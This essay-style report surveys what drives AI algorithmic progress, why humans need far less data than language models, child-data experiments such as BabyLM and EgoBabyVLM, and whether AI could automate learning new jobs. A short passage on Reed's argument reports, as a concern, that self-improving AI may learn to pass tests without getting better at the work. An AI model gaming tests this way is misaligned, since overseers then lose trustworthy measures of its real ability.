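Labs probably don't need to stop filtering yet. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens might beat training on one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a thousand times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. They extrapolate a long way to get this figure, from samples of at most ten billion tokens. The multiplier of 12, however, was measured on small models and may not hold at the frontier.

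### Attempts to account for all the progress

Other work has tried to divide all recent progress among its causes. Anson Ho, whose earlier estimate Whitfill criticized, guesses in a review for Epoch AI that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. His estimate includes post-training. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds it hard to believe that changes in design explain such a large gain, because the two models are not that different.

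He thinks better data and scale-dependent designs were both important, but isn't sure they account for the total. Data is a better explanation in some cases, such as the past year's improvements, which came without much growth in training compute. However, some of the gain from data comes from compute that isn't counted. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of the training compute, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

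Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, worked through a concrete case. A small open project called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73, whereas OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might break down as follows:

- 6× from cheaper hardware
- 5× from better learning algorithms
- 2.5× from code that makes better use of the hardware
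- 8× from better data, since nanochat trained on carefully selected educational pages

He offers this as a check that his account is plausible. He chose factors that multiply to exactly 600, so the example can't confirm them. They are consistent with Patel and Han's conclusion that data contributed more than the learning algorithm.

Critics thought Byrnes gave too little credit to algorithms. One pointed out that the MIT team had tested only six improvements, and listed 15 others from recent Chinese models, including an optimizer called Muon that may halve the compute needed on its own. A member of the team replied that their study stops in 2023 and was not meant to cover these. Byrnes raised his estimate of the gain from algorithmic improvements since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, to about tenfold.

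The same critic noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a common-sense benchmark. He took this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training collection had about 20 times as much text from books. Nobody can settle the argument from the published scores, because Gopher differed from the others in both data and recipe.

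Another commenter objected to splitting the credit at all. Practice problems with checkable answers are useful only to a lab that knows how to train a model on them, and reinforcement learning needs such problems to work. When neither ingredient achieves much alone, there is no correct way to split the credit between them. The grid's answer depended on the order of the changes, which is a mild version of this difficulty. The difficulty is more severe for reinforcement learning, which accounts for many of the gains of the past two years, but Patel and Han studied only pretraining.

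Efficiency is also an incomplete measure of what better designs achieve. Patel and Han stress that much research on models made larger training runs possible by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Small experiments don't measure this benefit, because a small model would have trained successfully without that research.

### What "better data" means in these experiments

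Most of the datasets in the grid are different selections from the same web archive. Between 2019 and 2025, their makers got better at extracting text from web pages, removing duplicates and choosing which pages to keep. They did not ask the writers what they meant. If a page quotes a builder shouting "Slab!" without explaining why, a better filter can keep or drop the page but can't add the explanation.

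The gain probably came mainly from the choice of training pages, not the amount of text. Under the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ operations is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText had nine billion tokens, enough to avoid repetition.

This is good evidence that the wrong kind of data can hold a model back, but almost no evidence on whether models also perform worse because nobody recorded people's intentions. A filter might help a little with that problem, since textbooks and lessons tend to state what other writing leaves unsaid, but none of these studies measured the effect. The benchmarks couldn't have detected it, because they consist mostly of questions with a fixed right answer and don't test whether a model understands what a client wants.

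A grid of training runs could test the claim about missing intentions. One set of models would train on ordinary conversations, a second on the same conversations with the speakers' private reasons attached, and a third on the conversations plus an equal amount of other text. Researchers would repeat this with several recipes and compute budgets, then score the models on vague requests from new people. The *ThoughtTrace* experiment came closest to this design, but it used one small model and a general test of following instructions.

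Even if we knew exactly what drove past progress, that would not identify the next bottleneck. Selecting better pages from a fixed archive must eventually stop helping, and further progress from data would then depend on new recordings, synthetic text or practice tasks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that data shortages will slow progress but not stop it. It is even harder to predict which model designs will matter. Some may show their advantage only at large scale, as the transformer largely did, so a small experiment today could miss the most important one.

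## Why people need far less data, and whether a better learner would

A shortage of good data would matter less if models could learn more from each page, and people show that this is possible. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, Patel supposes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 12 million words a year and 200 million by adulthood. The largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, or roughly 50,000 to a million times as much language.

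Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, gives similar figures for children. He told Stanford Engineering that a 16-month-old has probably heard 15 million words, while GPT-3 learned from 500 billion. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his estimate that toddlers start forming sentences after 10 to 30 million words. Frank says that GPT-2 trained on 30 million words is "a nonsense generator".

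The gap also appears in driving. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel reckons that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting everything the teenager has experienced since birth.

The comparison is partly unfair because the models learn law, medicine and dozens of languages from those trillions of tokens, and nobody learns all of that from 200 million words. A model that only had to know what one person knows might need far less text. Patel's evidence about single skills is therefore stronger. An experienced programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but labs hire hundreds of experts to teach an already trained model each new kind of work.

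### Evolution and the senses

Patel argues that the genome is too small for evolution to have done most of people's learning for them, which might otherwise explain why they seem to learn from little data. The genome has about three billion letters, which fit into less than a gigabyte at two bits each, while a model with five trillion parameters takes up terabytes. The genome therefore can't store the strength of every connection in the brain.

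That is a good reply to the idea that babies are born already trained, but a small genome could still give them a large head start. One reader of willdepue, a newsletter about AI, points out that a fruit fly learns to avoid a smell after a single electric shock. A learner that considers a million possible rules equally likely needs about 20 bits of evidence to find the right one. If evolution has narrowed the list to eight, three bits are enough, and a short list takes little space to store in the genome.

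Patel thinks evolution found something like good training settings and objectives, and that the brain does the equivalent of training during a person's life. If he is right, people have a better training recipe than models do, as the architecture view holds.

Patel estimates that including what people see, hear and touch would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If we compare 10 to 100 billion with 10 to 100 trillion, the gap shrinks to a factor of 100 to 10,000. But he doubts that the extra data explain human intelligence, because blind people and deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else. Deaf people who rely on reading and sign language may also take in far fewer than 200 million words.

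This shows that people can do without any one of these streams of data. It is a weaker reply to the claim that models lack data about meaning, because a deaf child learning to sign can still see what the signer points at, and a blind child can still touch the cup a parent is naming. Both learn words from people who want something and who react when the child misunderstands.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

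Patel's figures cover what a model reads in training. A trained model can also learn from material in its prompt, sometimes from very little. A reader commenting on Dwarkesh, Patel's site, suggested that models may already learn a new language this way from less data than people need. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 (2024) gives this some support. The researchers put a grammar manual for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, into the model's prompt, and the model then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

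The model had already trained on trillions of tokens, but the person had also spent a lifetime learning. So the gap between trained models and educated adults may be smaller than the difference in total data suggests, at least when someone has written a manual. Forethought also considers learning within a prompt much more efficient than training, though with serious weaknesses. One is that the model loses what it learned when the session ends, unless software saves it. Labs spend billions of dollars on expert demonstrations, which they would have little reason to do if prompts could already replace training for most jobs.

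### What a much larger model would save

On the compute view, people need less data because their brains are bigger than current models. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses counts as one parameter, the brain has about 20 times as many parameters as Patel estimates the largest models have. Larger models do learn more from the same text.

Under the Chinchilla scaling law, however, even an infinitely large model could reach the same loss with only about 8.5 times less text, because extra parameters can't remove the part of the loss that comes from finite data. That saving would still leave the smallest estimate of the language gap, a factor of 50,000, at nearly 6,000. With 200 million tokens, the formula gives an infinitely large model a loss of about 3.64, compared with 1.94 for the real model with 70 billion parameters. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of under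 3% and about 14% for the correct next token.

Two readers on Dwarkesh objected to using loss as the standard. One noted that people would be much worse than language models at guessing the next token. This objection is strong, because an excellent lawyer may be unable to predict legal documents word for word. The other suggested that a small drop in loss might let a model learn new tasks much faster. The factor of 8.5 therefore limits how far this recipe can reduce the text needed to predict equally well, but a competent system might need less text than that.

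The formula also comes from experiments with plenty of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked what a lab should do if it had unlimited compute but could get no more data. They used 200 million tokens of web text, which is also Patel's estimate for a person.

The usual approach is to train a larger model and repeat the text. When Kim and colleagues tried this, it soon stopped working, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, probably because the larger model was memorizing the text. They found two remedies. The first was weight decay, which makes memorizing harder by pulling every parameter toward zero during training. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the standard one. The second was to train several models separately and average their predictions.

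They fitted curves to the results and estimated the lowest loss each method could reach.

| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 | none |
| One model of unlimited size, with stronger weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Unlimited number of such models, averaged | 3.17 | 5.17× |

The models trained in *Pre-training under infinite compute* came fairly close to these limits. A single model with 1.4 billion parameters cut the data needed by a factor of 2.09, and an average of five cut it by a factor of 3.75. One small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the group's advantage, so the final system need not be large. On mathematical text, the paper reports a 17.5-fold data saving over ordinary continued training.

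These results support the compute view, since all the methods use extra computation to reduce the amount of text needed. They also show that training settings matter, because making the model larger didn't help until the researchers changed the weight decay. But the savings are tiny compared with the 50,000-fold gap. As the amount of text grows, the fitted curves fall at almost the same rate for every method, so the methods should save about as much at larger scales, which would not close the gap with people. We also can't multiply the factors of 5.17 and 8.5 together, because both already include the benefit of larger models.

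### Training on what children hear and see

If children need so few words because they also have information about situations and intentions, a model given that information should need fewer words too. If children learn in a better way, a better-designed model should do well on the words alone. Experiments with child-sized datasets test both predictions.

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to training on 10 million or 100 million words (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). At Patel's rate, a child would hear 10 million words in ten months and 100 million in eight or nine years. Models in the standard tracks can go through the text up to ten times, and there is no limit on compute (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026).

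Models can learn a lot of grammar from small amounts of text. Alex Warstadt and colleagues reported in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that the winners of the first round beat models trained on trillions of words. In many of the tests, the model has to pick the acceptable sentence from a pair such as "The slabs are heavy" and "The slabs is heavy". That is much easier than holding a conversation, the ability that impresses Frank in toddlers.

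The second round produced some evidence for each view. Michael Hu and colleagues found in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) that entries which used more compute generally scored higher, and that the best entries changed the training data, the objective and the architecture. The winner learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. But no entry in the track that combined text with images beat the organizers' own models. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that neither dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough to make a small model communicate.

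Written text leaves out most of what a child sees, so other researchers have used recordings from cameras on children's heads. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video and speech from a single child. The model matched a word to the right one of four pictures about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Science News' *How do babies learn words?* reports that the model confused "hand" with "sand" because most of its pictures of hands came from the beach. The result shows that a simple learner can pick up some words from a child's surroundings, but it doesn't show that children learn them in the same way.

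A larger study, *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. Two kinds of model trained on 863 hours of video from 31 children both performed close to chance on tests of words and grammar. When the researchers trained the same designs on a similar number of captioned photos, the models came close to the performance of CLIP, which had learned from a huge collection of web images.

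Captions describe what is in the picture, while parents often talk about something else. A father may say "time for your bath" while his daughter is looking at a toy truck. To measure this, Lin and colleagues had CLIP score how well the words matched the picture at each moment, then shuffled the words and scored them again. They compared the two sets of scores on a scale from 0, where shuffling makes no difference, to 1. The captioned photos got 0.916, instructional videos 0.193 and the children's videos only 0.012.

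Lin and colleagues conclude that well-matched data matter more than the choice between their two designs. That seems right for current models, but children learn from this kind of poorly matched experience, which suggests that they have a better way of using it. Lin and colleagues have set up a public challenge on this question, in which entrants may train only on the children's videos. If a new design does well, then the learning method was the main obstacle for this kind of data.

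A failure would be harder to interpret, because the 863 hours add up to about ten weeks of one child's waking life. The videos also leave out touch, and the model can't reach for a cup or ask for its name. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) lists three possible causes of the gap: concepts that children already have, information from several senses, and interaction with other people. The first cause supports the architecture view, and the second supports the data view. Interaction supports both, because a learner that acts differently also receives different data.

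In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, the psycholinguist Caroline Rowland also stresses that children explore and keep creating new chances to learn. A model may also learn some language from sound alone. Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) reported in the Russian science magazine N + 1 that a network trained on recordings of a thousand days of speech around infants built its vocabulary at about the same pace as real children.

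### Whether a better learner could replace missing practice

Even a learner as efficient as a child would need something to learn from. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI companies have no suitable data for most skills. Models become good at what they practice, he says, and the web mostly contains descriptions of tasks instead of records of people doing them. Code is an exception, because a file of code is the finished work. For closing an investment deal or negotiating with a militia, there are only memoirs and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary without any games.

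He therefore thinks better sample efficiency doesn't address the main problem. A learner that is 100 times as efficient could learn a skill from ten examples instead of 1,000, but no gain in efficiency helps a lab that has no examples.

Reed also doubts that labs could simulate the practice. A simulated customer can have only the preferences its designers know about, while real customers reveal theirs by what they buy. An AI that improves itself against tests may also learn to pass them without getting better at the work. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automated graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of programming skill.

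But "none" is too strong for many skills. Commentary on chess contains some information about how to play, and the general-purpose Claude Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated robot better than most systems built for robots. Reed's argument is stronger for preferences and for knowledge that people have never written down. A reader of willdepue who advises companies on using Claude reports that these companies "can hardly describe their workflows".

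In September 2026, Forethought gave the most detailed reply to arguments like Reed's. It expects AI to become good at AI research first, since labs can observe that work directly and build practice tasks for it. Thousands of automated researchers would then look for a learner that needs as little data as a person. AI companies would collect data about other jobs only after that. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the learner would have about 300 years of experience per job to study.

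The plan's value depends on that new learner. A thousand people working full time for four months would produce fewer than 700,000 hours of recordings. Patel says that current methods have not been able to teach robots complex, open-ended tasks even with millions of hours of demonstrations.

Reed and Forethought agree that AI would need data from real work, but they disagree about whether researchers could develop the new learner before they had that data. Reed asks how anyone could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to try it on. Forethought answers that a learning method usually transfers well to new fields, even though a trained network transfers poorly. The method behind AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, and the transformer went from text to images, sound and robots. Human brains evolved for life on the savanna, yet they can learn string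 theory. Researchers could develop a method on programming tasks, then check whether it also learns computer games, accounting software and badly designed government systems.

These examples show that a learning method can work in many fields, but only the human example shows one working with little data. AlphaZero played millions of practice games, and transformers needed large new collections of images and recordings. Forethought accepts that it is unclear how much more sample-efficient language model training has become, and is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match people's sample efficiency. It puts more hope in combining several approaches, including learning within a prompt and training on synthetic data.

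Forethought also notes that its plan would create a problem, because an AI that needs a lot of data may be worse at using a design it invents than at using the transformer. Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of posts, lessons and programs about it, but nobody will have written any about the new design. The AI could write practice material for itself, though this would take time and compute. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the length of the period of rapid progress.

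Companies might also refuse to share records of their work, since those records often give them an advantage. Forethought expects many companies to agree to deals in which the trained AI works only for them. It guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the new learner's arrival. That timeline seems optimistic for jobs whose results take years to appear, such as architecture, where recording 1,000 architects for four months would not reveal which of their buildings will leak.

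### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

Some evidence now supports the first step of Forethought's plan. METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

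The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If AI caused 80% of that speedup, it adds about 0.7 times the old rate of progress. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

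Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

The estimate makes it more plausible that automated researchers could search for a better learner, and METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But the estimate measures how quickly models improve, not how much data they need. AI could speed up research by writing thousands of new practice tasks, which would make models better without making them more efficient learners. Reed already expects rapid progress on well-specified tasks, so we can't judge from this result whether he is right about everything else.

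### What no learner could work out

A better learner wouldn't need some of the data that labs collect today. A model may need thousands of examples to learn how to lay out a financial report, while a new employee needs a few examples and some corrections. The model's other examples add little that a good learner couldn't work out from the first few.

A recent experiment suggests that some of this skill can come from computation alone. Researchers at Tel Aviv University and Stanford trained two models together, one that invented sequences of symbols and one that learned to predict them. Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026) reports that the second model, trained only on these invented sequences, got better at predicting real language, music, computer code and DNA as it trained with more compute. The researchers stressed that the method cannot teach a model facts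 about the world, but they hope it will help models learn faster once they get real data.

Even a better learner can't infer a fact that the available records don't determine. Suppose a client likes one of eight tile finishes and her messages give no clue which. No amount of skill can recover the answer from those messages, and studying 10,000 other bathrooms wouldn't settle it either, but asking her three yes-or-no questions would.

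The same is true of whether a new drug works, or which supplier's slabs will crack next winter. A better learner could choose more informative experiments and learn more from each result, but somebody would still have to run them. Some preferences don't exist yet. A client who has never seen a bathroom without handles may not know whether she wants one until a designer shows her a drawing.
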